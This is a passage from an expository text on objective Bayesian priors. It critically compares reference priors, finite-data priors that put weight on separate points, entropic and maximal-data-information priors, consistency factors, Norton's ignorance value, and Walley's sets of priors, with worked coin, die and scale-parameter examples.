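For several parameters, Bernardo's method depends on which one we care about. Maximising the information about all of them together would instead lead back to Jeffreys's 1/σ². If we care about θ and need λ only to calculate the probability of the data, the method first finds the reference prior for λ with θ held fixed. It then averages the sampling model over λ, which leaves a model that contains only θ, and finds the reference prior for that. When the prior for λ is improper, the method does this on a growing series of bounded ranges and takes the limit.

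For normal measurements the result is 1/σ if we are interested in either μ or σ. If we are interested in the ratio φ = μ/σ, it is

σ^(−2)(1 + φ²/2)^(−1/2).

This prior removes the second marginalisation paradox of Stone and Dawid. Clara, who uses all the measurements, and David, who uses only the statistic r, agree about the ratio when David's prior is (1 + φ²/2)^(−1/2).

Someone who uses reference priors can still assign two probabilities to one proposition from the same data and model. Since σ is positive, μ is above zero exactly when μ/σ is. With two measurements, 0 and 1, the probability that μ is positive is 0.75 under the reference prior for μ and 0.83 under the reference prior for μ/σ. A similar conflict arose when a single person applied the principle of indifference to the side of a cube and then to its volume. Here the conflict comes from the choice of which quantity to ask about,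 not from the choice of coordinates, because the prior for each question is invariant.

The effect appears in ordinary problems, such as measuring the two sides α and β of a rectangle with equal, known errors. The reference prior for either side is uniform, but for the area αβ, *Reference Analysis* gives √(nα² + mβ²), where n and m are the numbers of measurements of α and β. So this prior depends on the experimental design as well as on the quantity being estimated. Bernardo again replies that a prior that leaves as much as possible to learn about the sides may leave less to learn about the area, and that neither prior is meant to express a belief.

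Applied statisticians continue to use the method. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026) adopts a reference prior because the Jeffreys prior becomes hard to derive and interpret with many parameters, and orders the parameters by their importance. *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution* (2025) reports that the Jeffreys and reference priors coincide in a two-parameter model whichever parameter comes first, and attributes this to the model's structure. However, the formula it uses multiplies

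√(I₁₁ − I₁₂²/I₂₂) by √I₂₂,

which equals √det I in every model. Applied to the normal mean and standard deviation, it would return 1/σ², not Bernardo's 1/σ. The agreement therefore comes from the formula and is no evidence that the order is harmless.

### Priors on separate points

Bernardo's definition assumes endless repetitions. If we instead maximise E for the data we will really collect, we get a very different prior. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2017) shows that the best prior for a single toss puts probability ½ on θ = 0 and ½ on θ = 1. The toss then reveals which value is true, which gives ln 2 of information, the most possible with two outcomes. For two tosses, the best prior puts 15/34 on each of 0 and 1, and 2/17 on ½.

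For each θ, we can calculate how far the distribution of the data under θ diverges from the average distribution p(x). The best prior puts weight only where this divergence is largest, since otherwise we could increase E by moving weight to a θ with a larger divergence. With finite data, the divergence is a smooth curve that usually reaches its maximum only at isolated points, so the best prior puts all its weight on those points. As the number of tosses grows, the points become more numerous and closer together, and the distribution of weight approaches the Jeffreys prior.

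The following table gives E for three priors on the coin:

| Prior | E for 1 toss | E for 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in θ | 0.19 | 4.2 |
| Jeffreys | 0.31 | 4.3 |
| ½ at 0 and ½ at 1 | 0.69 | 0.7 |

Under the prior chosen for one toss, the other 9,999 tosses add no information about the coin. It is an absurd description of ignorance, because after a single head it makes tails impossible. The two-toss prior is little better, because after one head and one tail it makes us certain that the coin is exactly fair. Yet both priors are invariant under reparameterisation and maximise the same quantity as the reference prior does.

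Berger, Bernardo and Mendoza had discussed such difficulties in *On Priors That Maximize Expected Information* (1989). The later definition avoids them in two ways. Berger and colleagues consider only continuous priors that are positive everywhere, since nobody would believe an objective prior that excluded possible values. Bernardo also treats the limit of endless repetitions as part of the concept, not an approximation, because the prior should maximise the distance between what we know now and perfect knowledge. Both requirements are reasonable, but they go beyond the idea of learning as much as possible from the experiment at hand. The table also shows that the choice between smooth priors matters little once the limit is a good approximation. With 10,000 tosses, the expected information is only about 0.14 higher under the Jeffreys prior than under the uniform one, a fifth of the entropy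 of one fair toss.

Mattingly and colleagues reject the limit of unlimited data. They point out that John Kerrich, interned for five years, tossed his coin only about 10,000 times, and that in the limit the posterior no longer depends on which smooth prior we chose. They use the separate points to select simpler models, not to express beliefs. With many parameters, getting close to the limit can take an impossible amount of data. Their example is a model shaped like a cone. One parameter runs along the axis from 0 to 1 and is easy to measure. The others run around the cone, which is too narrow everywhere for the data to distinguish their values. The Jeffreys prior weights regions by volume, so it favours the wide end. With nine of these undetectable directions, it gives the narrow half of the axis a probability of 1/1024, although the data could determine our position along the axis just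 as easily there.

In *Far from Asymptopia* (2022), Abbott and Machta found the same effect in a model of radioactive decay with 26 unknown rates, observed at 26 times. The Jeffreys prior pulled the posterior more than 20 standard deviations away from the best fit to the data. The prior that maximised E for the actual amount of data had almost no bias of this kind, and it hardly changed when they added rates that the data could not resolve. Finding this prior requires heavy computation, and *Variational inference for approximate objective priors using neural networks* (2025) develops a way to approximate priors of this general kind. But the finite-data optimum depends on how many observations we plan to make, as well as how we plan to make them, so anyone who decides to collect more data would have to start again from a different prior.

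## Maximising the entropy of data and parameter together

Bernardo's method uses the sampling model to measure how much we can expect to learn from the data. A simpler idea is to choose the prior that maximises the entropy of the joint distribution of the data and the parameter. The resulting prior depends on the model, even though nobody has supplied a reference measure.

### Splitting the joint entropy

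The joint density is f(θ)p(x|θ), and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the joint entropy splits into two parts:

−∫∫ f(θ)p(x|θ) ln[f(θ)p(x|θ)] dx dθ = −∫ f(θ) ln f(θ) dθ + ∫ f(θ)S(θ) dθ.

Here S(θ) = −∫ p(x|θ) ln p(x|θ) dx is the entropy of the data when the parameter has the value θ. The sampling model fixes S(θ), so we can vary only f. With a Lagrange multiplier α for normalisation, setting the derivative with respect to f(θ) to zero gives

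−ln f(θ) − 1 + S(θ) − α = 0, and therefore f(θ) ∝ exp S(θ).

This prior favours parameter values whose data are hard to predict. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed and will be tossed once. S is ln 2 for the fair coin and 0 for the two-headed one, so the fair coin gets twice the weight, which gives it a probability of 2/3. The three pairs of coin and result then have probability 1/3 each. The same calculation made a 6 three times as probable as a 1 on Seidenfeld's die, where the parameter is the top face and the data are the comparison with the side spots. Our ignorance doesn't explain, in either case, why less predictable results should make a parameter value more probable.

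For a continuous parameter, the resulting prior also depends on the parameterisation, like the uniform prior. S(θ) is the entropy of the data's distribution at θ, and relabelling that distribution does not change it. So exp S has the same value in every coordinate, whereas a density has to change by the factor |dθ/dλ|. In Bernardo's expected information, a change of coordinate adds the same amount to two entropies, and the additions cancel. Here the change affects only the entropy of the prior, so it does not cancel.

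The sampling model may do little to help Anna and Ben. If they measure the iron cubes with a ruler whose errors are the same for every cube, S is constant. Anna's prior is then uniform in the side and Ben's is uniform in the volume, as they would be without the model.

### Abe's conjugate coordinate

Abe's *Conditional maximum-entropy method for selecting prior distributions in Bayesian statistics* (2014) adds a rule for choosing the coordinate. He bases it on statistical mechanics, where physicists calculate entropy over conjugate pairs of positions and momenta. Abe calls the data x and the parameter θ conjugate if the variance of x is proportional to 1/θ². He measures volume by dx dθ, divided by constants that remove the units, and maximises the joint entropy over the prior alone. He justifies varying only the prior by comparing the data to a fast-moving physical variable and the parameter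 to a slow one that the fast one does not disturb.

For a scale parameter σ, stretching a distribution by a factor σ adds ln σ to its entropy, so S = ln σ plus a constant. The variance is proportional to σ², which makes θ = 1/σ the conjugate coordinate. In that coordinate, exp S is proportional to 1/θ, so the prior is dθ/θ, which becomes dσ/σ in terms of σ. Jeffreys and Jaynes recommended this same prior.

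If we use σ as the coordinate, exp S is proportional to σ and the prior is σdσ. Abe points this out, rejects σdσ because it keeps increasing with σ, and concludes that finding the conjugate pair is crucial. But then the choice between the two priors comes from his rule, not from entropy. The two priors are very different, since only σdσ is uniform in the variance.

The rule works for scale parameters because of a symmetry. A change of unit that multiplies x by a also divides 1/σ by a, so the product dx dθ stays the same. Jaynes had derived dσ/σ from the same symmetry without using the entropy of the data. Abe in effect relies on this symmetry directly for Lévy distributions, whose tails are so heavy that they have no variance, and finds the conjugate coordinate from how the distribution scales.

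Where this symmetry is missing, the rule gives little guidance. The variance does not depend on a location parameter μ, so μ has no conjugate partner, and Abe uses μ itself. The rule does not exclude μ³, which would lead to a different prior. For one toss of a coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, the variance is θ(1 − θ), and the conjugate coordinate would have to be 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). This cannot serve as a parameter, because it has the same value at θ = 0.3 and θ = 0.7.

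### The Poisson rate

Abe also applies his method to counts, such as the number of radioactive decays in a fixed time, which follow a Poisson distribution with mean θ. The variance is θ, so the conjugate coordinate is 1/√θ. Its derivative is proportional to θ^(−3/2), which gives the prior

f(θ) ∝ θ^(−3/2) exp S(θ).

The entropy of a Poisson distribution has no simple formula, and Abe calculated it numerically. He reports that the prior follows 1/θ up to a mean of about 100 and then falls very rapidly. He presents this crossover as a new result and suggests that it suppresses very large fluctuations.

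The fall cannot be real, because the prior should follow 1/θ more and more closely as θ grows. For large θ the Poisson distribution is close to a normal distribution with variance θ, so its entropy S approaches ½ ln(2πeθ). Then exp S approaches √(2πeθ), and the prior approaches √(2πe)/θ.

Adell, Lekuona and Yu (2010), in *Sharp Bounds on the Entropy of the Poisson Law and Related Quantities*, proved upper and lower bounds that hold for every positive mean. At θ = 100 their bounds put the entropy between 3.7205 and 3.7208, while the large-θ formula gives 3.7215. The error in exp S is therefore less than 0.1 per cent at the point where Abe's curve turns down, and it shrinks as θ increases. *Entropies of the Poisson distribution as functions of intensity* (2024) also reports that the asymptotic formula fits the entropy very closely in numerical comparisons for all means above 1. Even without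 these results, the entropy of a count is never negative, so exp S is at least 1 and the prior can never fall faster than θ^(−3/2).

The likeliest explanation is a numerical error. Abe calculated the entropy from

S(θ) = θ − θ ln θ + e^(−θ) Σ (θⁿ/n!) ln n!.

At θ = 120 the first two terms add up to −454.5 and the sum is 458.3, so the entropy is 3.8, and losing less than one per cent of the sum would remove all of it. 120ⁿ is too large for ordinary double-precision arithmetic when n is above 148. A program that dropped the terms with n above 148 would lose only 0.6 per cent of the probability, but its computed entropy would fall from 3.8 to 0.2, and the prior would appear to drop by a factor of 36. Abe's program may not have done this, but an error of this kind would produce a sharp fall just above 100.

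The true prior departs from 1/θ when θ is small, where the entropy is close to zero and the prior behaves like θ^(−3/2). At θ = 0.01 the prior is about 2.6 times as high as the 1/θ curve that it follows for large θ.

### Adding the Fisher volume

Another way to avoid choosing a coordinate is to maximise the relative entropy of the joint distribution. John Skilling proposed priors of this kind, known as entropic priors, for discrete distributions, and Carlos Rodríguez extended them to continuous ones. Caticha (2000), in *Maximum Entropy, Fluctuations and Priors*, derives one by maximising

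−∫∫ f(θ)p(x|θ) ln{f(θ)p(x|θ) / [√det I(θ) m(x)]} dx dθ.

The reference measure for the data is m(x), and the one for the parameter is √det I(θ), the Fisher volume, which is also the Jeffreys prior. The same calculation as before gives

f(θ) ∝ exp S(θ) √det I(θ),

where S is now the entropy of the data relative to m(x).

This prior is the same distribution in every parameterisation, because exp S does not change and the Fisher volume transforms as a density. The result would also be invariant if any other density replaced the Fisher volume, or if exp S were replaced by exp(−S) or left out. The invariance comes entirely from the volume that Caticha put in. Caticha and Preuss also attribute it to this factor in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Data Analysis*, and call the volume a "natural but still subjective choice".

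Caticha says that the reference measure for θ describes our state before we learn the sampling model, and that only this state is truly non-informative. This raises a further difficulty for the justification, because we need the sampling model to calculate the Fisher volume.

Maximising the joint entropy multiplies the Jeffreys prior by exp S, which does not reliably improve it. For normal measurements with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/σ² and exp S to σ. Their product is proportional to 1/σ, which Caticha and Preuss (2003), in *Entropic Priors*, identify as the usual prior for a scale. But if μ is known, the Jeffreys prior is already proportional to 1/σ, and multiplying it by exp S gives a uniform prior in σ instead.

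Caticha recognised that repeated experiments cause a worse problem. The entropy of N independent observations is N times that of one, so the factor becomes exp[NS(θ)]. If we plan N tosses of the coin that is either fair or two-headed, the fair coin gets 2ᴺ times the prior weight of the two-headed one. A run of N heads is 2ᴺ times as probable with the two-headed coin, so the two factors of 2ᴺ cancel and we give each coin probability 1/2, however large N is. If we had started from equal probabilities, ten heads would have reduced the probability of the fair coin to 1/1025.

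For the normal measurements, the prior becomes σ^(N−2). Multiplying it by the likelihood's factor of σ^(−N) leaves σ^(−2), and the posterior is improper no matter how many measurements we make. Abe's formula has the same problem if we apply it to all N measurements at once.

Caticha's first answer was that discarding all but one of the results turns a repeated experiment into a single one, so both must have the same prior. He therefore kept the formula for N = 1. Caticha and Preuss later obtained this independence by adding a constraint on the expected value of S(θ). Nobody knows that value, but the constraint replaces N by an adjustable number α:

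f(θ) ∝ exp[αS(θ)] √det I(θ).

Caticha and Preuss then use maximum entropy again to find a distribution for α, and average over it. Rodríguez had interpreted his own α as a virtual number of earlier observations and treated it like any other parameter. They object that treating it this way leads to an endless chain of further parameters.

For normal data their solution needs a lower limit σ_L for the standard deviation. With no upper limit, the distribution for α gives no weight to α = 1, the value that led to 1/σ, or to anything above it. The averaged prior for σ is

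f(σ) = (2/σ) K₀(2√ln(σ/σ_L)),

where K₀ is a standard function that decreases roughly exponentially. This is a proper prior, but half of its probability lies between σ_L and 1.5σ_L. If all we know is that σ is at least 1 millimetre, it is an even bet that σ is below 1.5 millimetres. Caticha and Preuss would not regard this as a failure to express ignorance, since they are not looking for a completely non-informative prior. They want to turn knowledge of the sampling model into a prior, and they regard the limits on σ as further information that someone has to supply. But knowing a lower limit gives us no reason to expect σ to be close to it.

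### Zellner's opposite sign

The econometrician Arnold Zellner had proposed a prior in the 1970s that treats the entropy of the data in the opposite way. His maximal data information prior maximises

G = −∫ f(θ)S(θ) dθ − ∫ f(θ) ln f(θ) dθ.

The first term is the average information in the sampling density, taking information as negative entropy. The second subtracts the information in the prior. Zellner and Min (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis, Model Selection and Prediction*, describe G as the expected logarithm of the ratio of the likelihood to the prior. Maximising it makes the information from the data as large as possible relative to the information in the prior. Only the sign of S differs from the joint entropy, so the solution is

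f(θ) ∝ exp[−S(θ)].

Zellner's prior favours parameter values whose data are easy to predict. It is plausible to choose this prior so that the data contribute as much as possible, but it is also plausible to reverse the sign and maximise the joint entropy, so that we commit ourselves as little as possible about the data and the parameter together. Ignorance of θ gives us no reason to prefer either choice.

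For a scale parameter, exp(−S) is proportional to 1/σ, so Zellner obtains dσ/σ by using σ as the coordinate. Abe obtained the same prior with the opposite sign because he used 1/σ. The following table gives the chance that σ is below 10 when we know that it lies between 1 and 100 and also know the location:

| Coordinate | exp S | exp(−S) | exp S with Fisher volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/σ | 1/2 | 100/101 | 1/11 |
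| ln σ | 1/11 | 10/11 | 1/11 |
| σ | 1/101 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| σ² | 1/1001 | 1/11 | 1/11 |

Either sign can give almost any answer if the Fisher volume is left out. Including it stops the answer from depending on the coordinate, but the answer isn't the 1/2 that Abe and Zellner both wanted.

Zellner's prior for a coin is more attractive. One toss has entropy −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ), so the prior is

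f(θ) = 1.6186 θ^θ (1 − θ)^(1−θ).

Zellner's prior density is 0.81 at θ = 1/2, a fair coin, and rises to 1.62 at θ = 0 and θ = 1. Zellner (2009), in *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"*, recommends this prior as a compromise. Jeffreys thought that Laplace's uniform prior gives too little weight to values of θ near 0 and 1, and that both his own prior and 1/[θ(1 − θ)] give too much. The probability that θ is below 0.1 is 0.10 under the uniform prior, 0.135 under Zellner's and 0.205 under the Jeffreys prior.

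Zellner has similar success with time series in which each value is b times the previous one plus noise of standard deviation σ. His prior is proportional to √(1 − b²)/σ, so it falls to zero at b = 1 and b = −1. The Jeffreys prior is infinite at both points, and Jeffreys himself found the infinity at −1 intolerable.

The coin prior nevertheless depends on using θ, so its reasonable shape in that coordinate is not evidence that θ is the right one. If we apply the same rule to the log odds, exp(−S) stays between ½ and 1 along an infinite line, so the prior is improper. Expressed in terms of θ, this prior behaves like Jaynes's 1/[θ(1 − θ)] near 0 and 1, and its posterior is likewise improper if every toss lands heads.

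Zellner's defence is that his priors are invariant under linear changes, and that he can make them invariant under other changes that matter in a given problem. Kass and Wasserman give the method. We list the coordinates we care about, add up the criterion G for all of them, and maximise the total. If the list contains θ and m other coordinates h₁(θ), …, hₘ(θ), the result is

f(θ) ∝ exp[−S(θ)] |h₁′(θ) … hₘ′(θ)|^(1/(m+1)).

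This is the geometric mean of the priors that the separate coordinates would give. Everyone who uses the same list reaches the same prior, whichever of its coordinates they start from. But the prior now depends on the list, as it depended before on the choice of coordinate. For the scale σ between 1 and 100, a list of σ and σ² gives a probability of 0.24 that σ is below 10. Adding 1/σ to the list raises this probability to 0.68.

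Kass and Wasserman report that Zellner also suggested a link with the Jeffreys prior. If we maximise G while fixing the expected logarithm of the Fisher volume, the prior becomes exp[−S(θ)] times a power of the Fisher volume. This prior is invariant under every reparameterisation only if the power is 1, which means the constraint must supply the whole Fisher volume factor.

The choice of coordinate for the data also matters. *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution* compares priors for a model of component lifetimes in which the probability of surviving beyond time t is 1/(1 + θt^β). The Jeffreys prior gives a proper posterior from any two different lifetimes, but Zellner's gives an improper one. The entropy of the lifetime distribution is 2 − ln β − (ln θ)/β, so Zellner's prior is proportional to βθ^(1/β). For any θ above 1, this grows so fast as β approaches zero that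 no amount of data can make the posterior proper. If engineers recorded the logarithm of each lifetime instead, the entropy would be 2 − ln β and the prior would be proportional to β, even though the logarithms contain the same information.

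## The case that no distribution expresses ignorance

Someone who knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1 is equally ignorant of every λ = g(θ), where g is a smooth increasing function that maps this interval onto itself. A density that expressed this ignorance would have to give every such λ the same density formula as θ. A short proof shows that no probability density can do this.

Take any two numbers a and b between 0 and 1. The function

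g(θ) = cθ/(1 − θ + cθ),

which Jaynes used for his newspaper readers, multiplies the odds by c, so a suitable c takes a to b. With c = 9, for example, it takes 0.5 to 0.9. Then λ is below b exactly when θ is below a, so these two events have the same probability. But λ and θ have the same density, so λ is also as likely to be below b as θ is. Therefore θ is as likely to be below a as below b. Since a and b could be any numbers in the range, every interval from 0 to a has the same probability. That probability must tend to 0 as a approaches 0 and to 1 as a approaches 1, and a constant cannot do both.

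Improper priors do not help. For any two intervals strictly inside the range, some smooth increasing change of parameter maps one to the other, so an invariant prior would give all such intervals the same weight w. Cutting one interval in two gives w = 2w, so w is zero or infinite.

Jaynes and Jeffreys avoided the contradiction because neither required a prior to keep the same form under every change of parameter. Other writers have concluded that looking for a non-informative prior is a mistake, though they disagree about what to do instead.

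### A factor in place of a prior

Podobnik and Živko start from the premise that a probability must rest on relevant information. Suppose physicists discover a new unstable particle. Experience with other particles makes them almost certain that its decay times t follow an exponential distribution,

p(t|τ) = (1/τ) e^(−t/τ),

but before they record the first decay they know nothing about the average lifetime τ. Podobnik and Živko conclude that the physicists have no basis for any probability distribution for τ. Bayes' theorem cannot supply one, because it only revises probabilities that someone already has.

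They therefore assign the first probabilities after the first measurement. Suppose that a measurement x₁ leads to a density for θ proportional to some function q(x₁, θ), which we do not yet know. We can add a second, independent measurement x₂ with Bayes' theorem, and the density becomes proportional to q(x₁, θ)p(x₂|θ). If we had taken the measurements in the opposite order, we would have q(x₂, θ)p(x₁|θ). The information is the same, so these two must agree up to a constant. Dividing both by p(x₁|θ)p(x₂|θ) shows that q(x₁, θ)/p(x₁|θ) and q(x₂, θ)/p(x₂|θ) are also the same function of θ, up to a constant. If we call this function π(θ), then

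f(θ|x) = π(θ)p(x|θ)/η(x),

where η(x) makes the total probability 1. This looks like Bayes' theorem with π(θ) in place of the prior. But Podobnik and Živko call π(θ) a consistency factor and insist that it is only a coefficient. It does not need a finite integral, and it gives no probabilities before the first measurement.

To find the factor, they require equivalent states of knowledge to lead to the same posterior probabilities. For a location parameter μ, the posterior distribution must shift with the zero of the scale. This leaves only the factors e^(cμ), the same ones found for priors that need only be proportional. Taking logarithms of t and τ turns the lifetime into a location parameter, so the corresponding factors for τ are its powers.

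Podobnik and Živko also require every probability to be testable, and of these powers only 1/τ agrees with long-run frequencies. A particle decays before the average lifetime τ in 63 per cent of cases. With the factor 1/τ, the probability that τ exceeds the single observed decay time is also 63 per cent. With 1/τ² it is 26 per cent, and with a constant factor the distribution is improper after a single decay.

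The method works only for parameters that we can turn into location parameters. Podobnik and Živko prove that no other continuous model has the symmetry it needs. If a continuous group of changes leaves the model and its range unchanged, we can choose coordinates for the data and the parameter in which every change is a shift. The probability that a measurement falls below x then depends only on the difference between the coordinates of x and the parameter, which makes the parameter a location parameter. Counts have no such group. For a few coin tosses, Podobnik and Živko suggest that it may be best to avoid numerical conclusions and wait until there are enough tosses to treat the number of heads as continuous.

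The consistency factor seems to differ from an improper prior only in interpretation. They exempt it from the rule for transforming densities. But the density for θ after a measurement must obey that rule, while the likelihood stays the same in every coordinate, so the factor has to change exactly as a prior would. They find the factor from the form of the sampling model, which Jaynes also used to find his priors. If that information is enough to determine π(θ), it is not obvious why it counts as no information when someone asks for a prior.

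Their proof also assumes that both measurements follow the same sampling model. Suppose we measure a large iron cube with a ruler and by water displacement, each with normal errors of constant size. If we start with the ruler, the factor, like the Jeffreys prior, is constant in the side s. If we start with the displacement, it is constant in the volume, and therefore proportional to s² in the side. We then add the other measurement with Bayes' theorem. From the same two readings, starting with the displacement gives a side of 11 centimetres 1.5 times as much weight relative to 9 centimetres as starting with the ruler does. The consistency theorem was meant to rule out this kind of dependence on order.

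In their 2008 paper, Podobnik and Živko say that non-informative priors necessarily lead to inconsistencies, but consistency factors do not remove all of them.

### Every prior carries information

Subjective Bayesians, who follow Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, treat a probability as one person's degree of belief, constrained only by the rules of probability. Kass and Wasserman point out that a subjectivist therefore has no pressing need for a way to express ignorance. On this view, Anna and Ben just have different opinions about the factory, and no rule requires them to agree. But subjectivists must then give up Jaynes's requirement that people with the same information assign the same probabilities.

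Irony and Singpurwalla questioned Bernardo about such priors in *Non-informative priors do not exist* (1997). He agreed that "any prior reflects some form of knowledge", including his own reference priors. He said that nobody should interpret these as probability distributions, and that they are positive functions we put into Bayes' theorem to get a posterior. Podobnik and Živko describe their factor in a similar way.

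A prior's predictions show what information it contains. With a uniform prior for a coin's chance of heads, every number of heads in ten tosses, from 0 to 10, has probability 1/11. Kass and Wasserman report an argument by the historian Stephen Stigler that this was Thomas Bayes's real reason for choosing the uniform prior, since it concerns results we can observe. Ten heads in a row has probability 0.09 under the uniform prior, 0.18 under the Jeffreys prior, and 0.001 if the coin is certainly fair. Applying maximum entropy to the 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails also gives 0.001. We would then give the next toss a probability of 1/2 after any number of heads, as if we knew the coin was fair. Each of these distributions is uniform over some quantity, and each implies definite predictions about the coin.

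Bernardo does not accept that we can do without a prior. He cites de Finetti's theorem about observations whose order does not matter to us. If, for any number of tosses, we give the same probability to all sequences with the same number of heads, then our probabilities are exactly those that some prior for θ would produce. He therefore calls it a mathematical fallacy to say that a prior does not exist. However, the theorem assumes that we already have probabilities for the observations. Podobnik and Živko could reply that someone who knows nothing about τ does not know what decay time to expect either, and so has no such probabilities. The theorem does establish that anyone who is prepared to bet on the first observation has a prior, whether or not they can write it down.

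Subjectivists also object to Bernardo's method because they think a prior should honestly express what the analyst knows and should not depend on the model. Besides his answer about scientific reporting, Bernardo told Irony and Singpurwalla that analysts have little hope of stating a detailed personal prior for all the parameters together in a model with many of them, so a prior chosen carefully by a formal rule may be the best option available.

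### The same value for every proposition

John Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, keeps the principle of indifference but gives up the assumption that a probability can represent ignorance. Suppose that exactly one of A, B and C is true and that we have no idea which. Nothing favours A over B, so they should get the same degree of belief. But nothing favours A over "B or C" either, so these should also get the same degree of belief. It follows that B has the same degree of belief as "B or C". The same reasoning gives every proposition that is neither certainly true nor certainly false the same value, which represents ignorance. This value cannot be a positive probability p, because the probability of "B or C" would then be 2p.

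Norton therefore accepts that every interval from 0 to *a* has the same value, which the proof at the start of this section showed is impossible for a probability. Anna and Ben no longer disagree, because they both give the ignorance value to a side below 1 centimetre and to a volume below 4 cubic centimetres, and they do not have to add these values together.

Norton's account, which has a separate value for ignorance, also gives different values to two propositions that might otherwise both get a probability of 1/2. We give 1/2 to heads on a fair coin because we know a lot about the coin, but if we give 1/2 to life around Sirius, it is because we know almost nothing about Sirius.

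It is much less clear how we would learn from evidence. To find the probability that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.4 after ten tosses, we would normally use Bayes' theorem, multiplying the likelihood by a prior and integrating, but we cannot do this with the ignorance value. We would need a further rule to get from this value to a probability. We could use a consistency factor for a location parameter, but for the coin this would again mean choosing a function of θ.

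Norton's argument also applies only to complete ignorance. Someone who knows that a die has six similar faces has a reason not to treat "six" and "any other face" alike. A statistician with a sampling model is somewhere between these two cases, and the dispute about non-informative priors concerns how much information that model provides.

### A set of priors

We can keep ordinary probabilities and still represent ignorance by using many priors at once. Peter Walley (1996) does this in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*. For a coin, his set contains every prior proportional to

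θ^(st − 1) (1 − θ)^(s(1 − t) − 1),

where t can be any number between 0 and 1. Here t is the probability of heads on the first toss, and s determines how strongly the prior resists the data, as if we had already seen s tosses. After r heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next one is

(r + st)/(n + s).

Before any tosses, the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1 over the set of priors, so the set commits us to nothing about the first toss. With s = 2 and three heads in ten tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (3 + 2t)/12, which ranges from 0.25 to 0.42. Laplace's prior gives 0.33, the Jeffreys prior 0.32 and Jaynes's 0.30, all within this range. After 30 heads in 100 tosses, the range narrows to between 0.29 and 0.31. Its width shows how much the conclusion still depends on the prior, which a single probability cannot show.

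Walley's set also solves the problem that, for repeated draws, probabilities depend on how we list the cases. Suppose three of the first ten marbles drawn from a bag are red. A uniform prior gives red a probability of 0.33 on the next draw if we list the colours as red and not red, but 0.27 if we list five colours. Walley's set gives a range of 0.25 to 0.42 with either list.

But the set still depends on the parameterisation. We could equally well describe the coin by u = θ², the chance of two heads in two tosses, and use the same formula with u in place of θ. The probability of heads on the first toss would again range from 0 to 1, but after three heads in ten tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss would range from 0.26 to 0.49. This range overlaps the one we got using θ, so the disagreement is milder than the one between Anna and Ben.

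A set containing every possible prior would not depend on the coordinate, but we could never learn anything from it. For any number between 0 and 1, some prior is so concentrated near that number that three heads in ten tosses, or 3,000 in 10,000, hardly move it. The range for the probability of heads on the next toss therefore stays at 0 to 1 whatever we observe. Walley avoids this by fixing s, which excludes priors that are too concentrated. The choice of s is an assumption about how fast we should learn, and it affects the answer. With s = 1, three heads in ten tosses give a range of 0.27 to 0.36.

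Even with a fixed s, the data may not narrow the range. Suppose we misread one toss in a hundred. As t approaches 0, the prior puts nearly all its probability on coins that almost never land heads. A single head would rule out a coin that never lands heads if we read every toss correctly, but here all three heads could be errors. That is very improbable, but a prior with a small enough t outweighs any fixed amount of data. The lower end of the range therefore stays at 0, and by the same argument the upper end stays at 1.

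### Entropy and conditioning

Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Why I Am Not an Objective Bayesian* (1979) that both invariance and maximum entropy conflict with conditioning, the rule for revising probabilities when we learn that something has happened. In the example of the ruler and the water displacement, invariance conflicts with conditioning because the posterior depends on which measurement we used to derive the prior.

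For entropy, Kass and Wasserman describe Seidenfeld's example of a die whose expected score is 3.5. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. We then learn that the die has landed on an odd number. We can include this information in two ways:

| Method | 1 | 3 | 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on an odd number | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Maximise entropy again with both constraints | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 3.5 |

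A defender of maximum entropy can say that the second calculation misuses the first constraint. The expected score was 3.5 before we knew that the result was odd, and we have no reason to keep it there afterwards. We should do so only if someone tells us that the odd results of this die average 3.5. I think this is the right answer for the example, but it requires us to know which facts are constraints and which are data, and we can't work that out from the entropy formula.

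Treating the constraint itself as data avoids the distinction only if we were certain of the constraint in advance, according to a theorem by Friedman and Shimony that Kass and Wasserman report. To treat it as data, we include statements about the expected score among the possible events and condition on the one we learn.

Before we hear anything about a die's expected score, maximum entropy gives each face 1/6, so the probability of a 1 or a 6 is 1/3. If we hear that the expected score is 4.5, maximum entropy raises this probability to 0.40, mostly because a 6 becomes more likely. For any expected score other than 3.5, the new probability is above 1/3. But if we update by conditioning, our present probability must equal the average of the probabilities we might move to, weighted by how likely we are to hear each statement. Since these probabilities are all at least 1/3, their average can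 equal 1/3 only if we are sure to hear that the expected score is 3.5.

Seidenfeld showed that the theorem also holds for relative entropy, so a different reference measure would not remove the conflict. Maximum entropy can still be a reasonable way to choose a prior before we start conditioning, but it cannot be a special case of conditioning, and we cannot alternate freely between the two.

### Zero and the kilogram

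Jaynes compared complete ignorance with zero in arithmetic. On this view, a theory of how evidence adds to our knowledge needs a starting point, even if nobody has ever been completely ignorant of anything. That is a fair reply to the objection that real people always know something.

Arithmetic has only one zero, but the coin has at least two candidates for a prior that plays the same role. Zero leaves other numbers unchanged when we add it to them. The corresponding prior in Bayes' theorem would leave the likelihood unchanged when we multiply by it, so it would be a constant. But a prior that is constant in the chance of heads, θ, is not constant in the odds. We could instead choose the prior whose posterior mean for θ is always the observed frequency of heads, which gives Jaynes's 1/[θ(1 − θ)].

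A more modest defence is that we can adopt a prior by convention even if no prior represents ignorance. When Savage remarked that nobody had defined what it means to "know nothing", Jeffreys replied, "but who needs a definition?" Kass and Wasserman take him to mean that a conventional rule is enough. They compare conventional priors to the default options in a computer program, which we use when we cannot easily say what we want. Using such a prior may amount to admitting that we are ignorant, even though the prior does not describe our ignorance. Statisticians can then choose between defaults by how well they perform in practice.

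Choosing a prior by convention is riskier than Jeffreys's comparison with units of measurement suggests. Switching from kilograms to pounds multiplies every weight by the same factor and changes no conclusion, whereas switching priors changes the probabilities of the same events. Agreeing on a convention ensures that everyone gets the same answer, but it may be a poor one.

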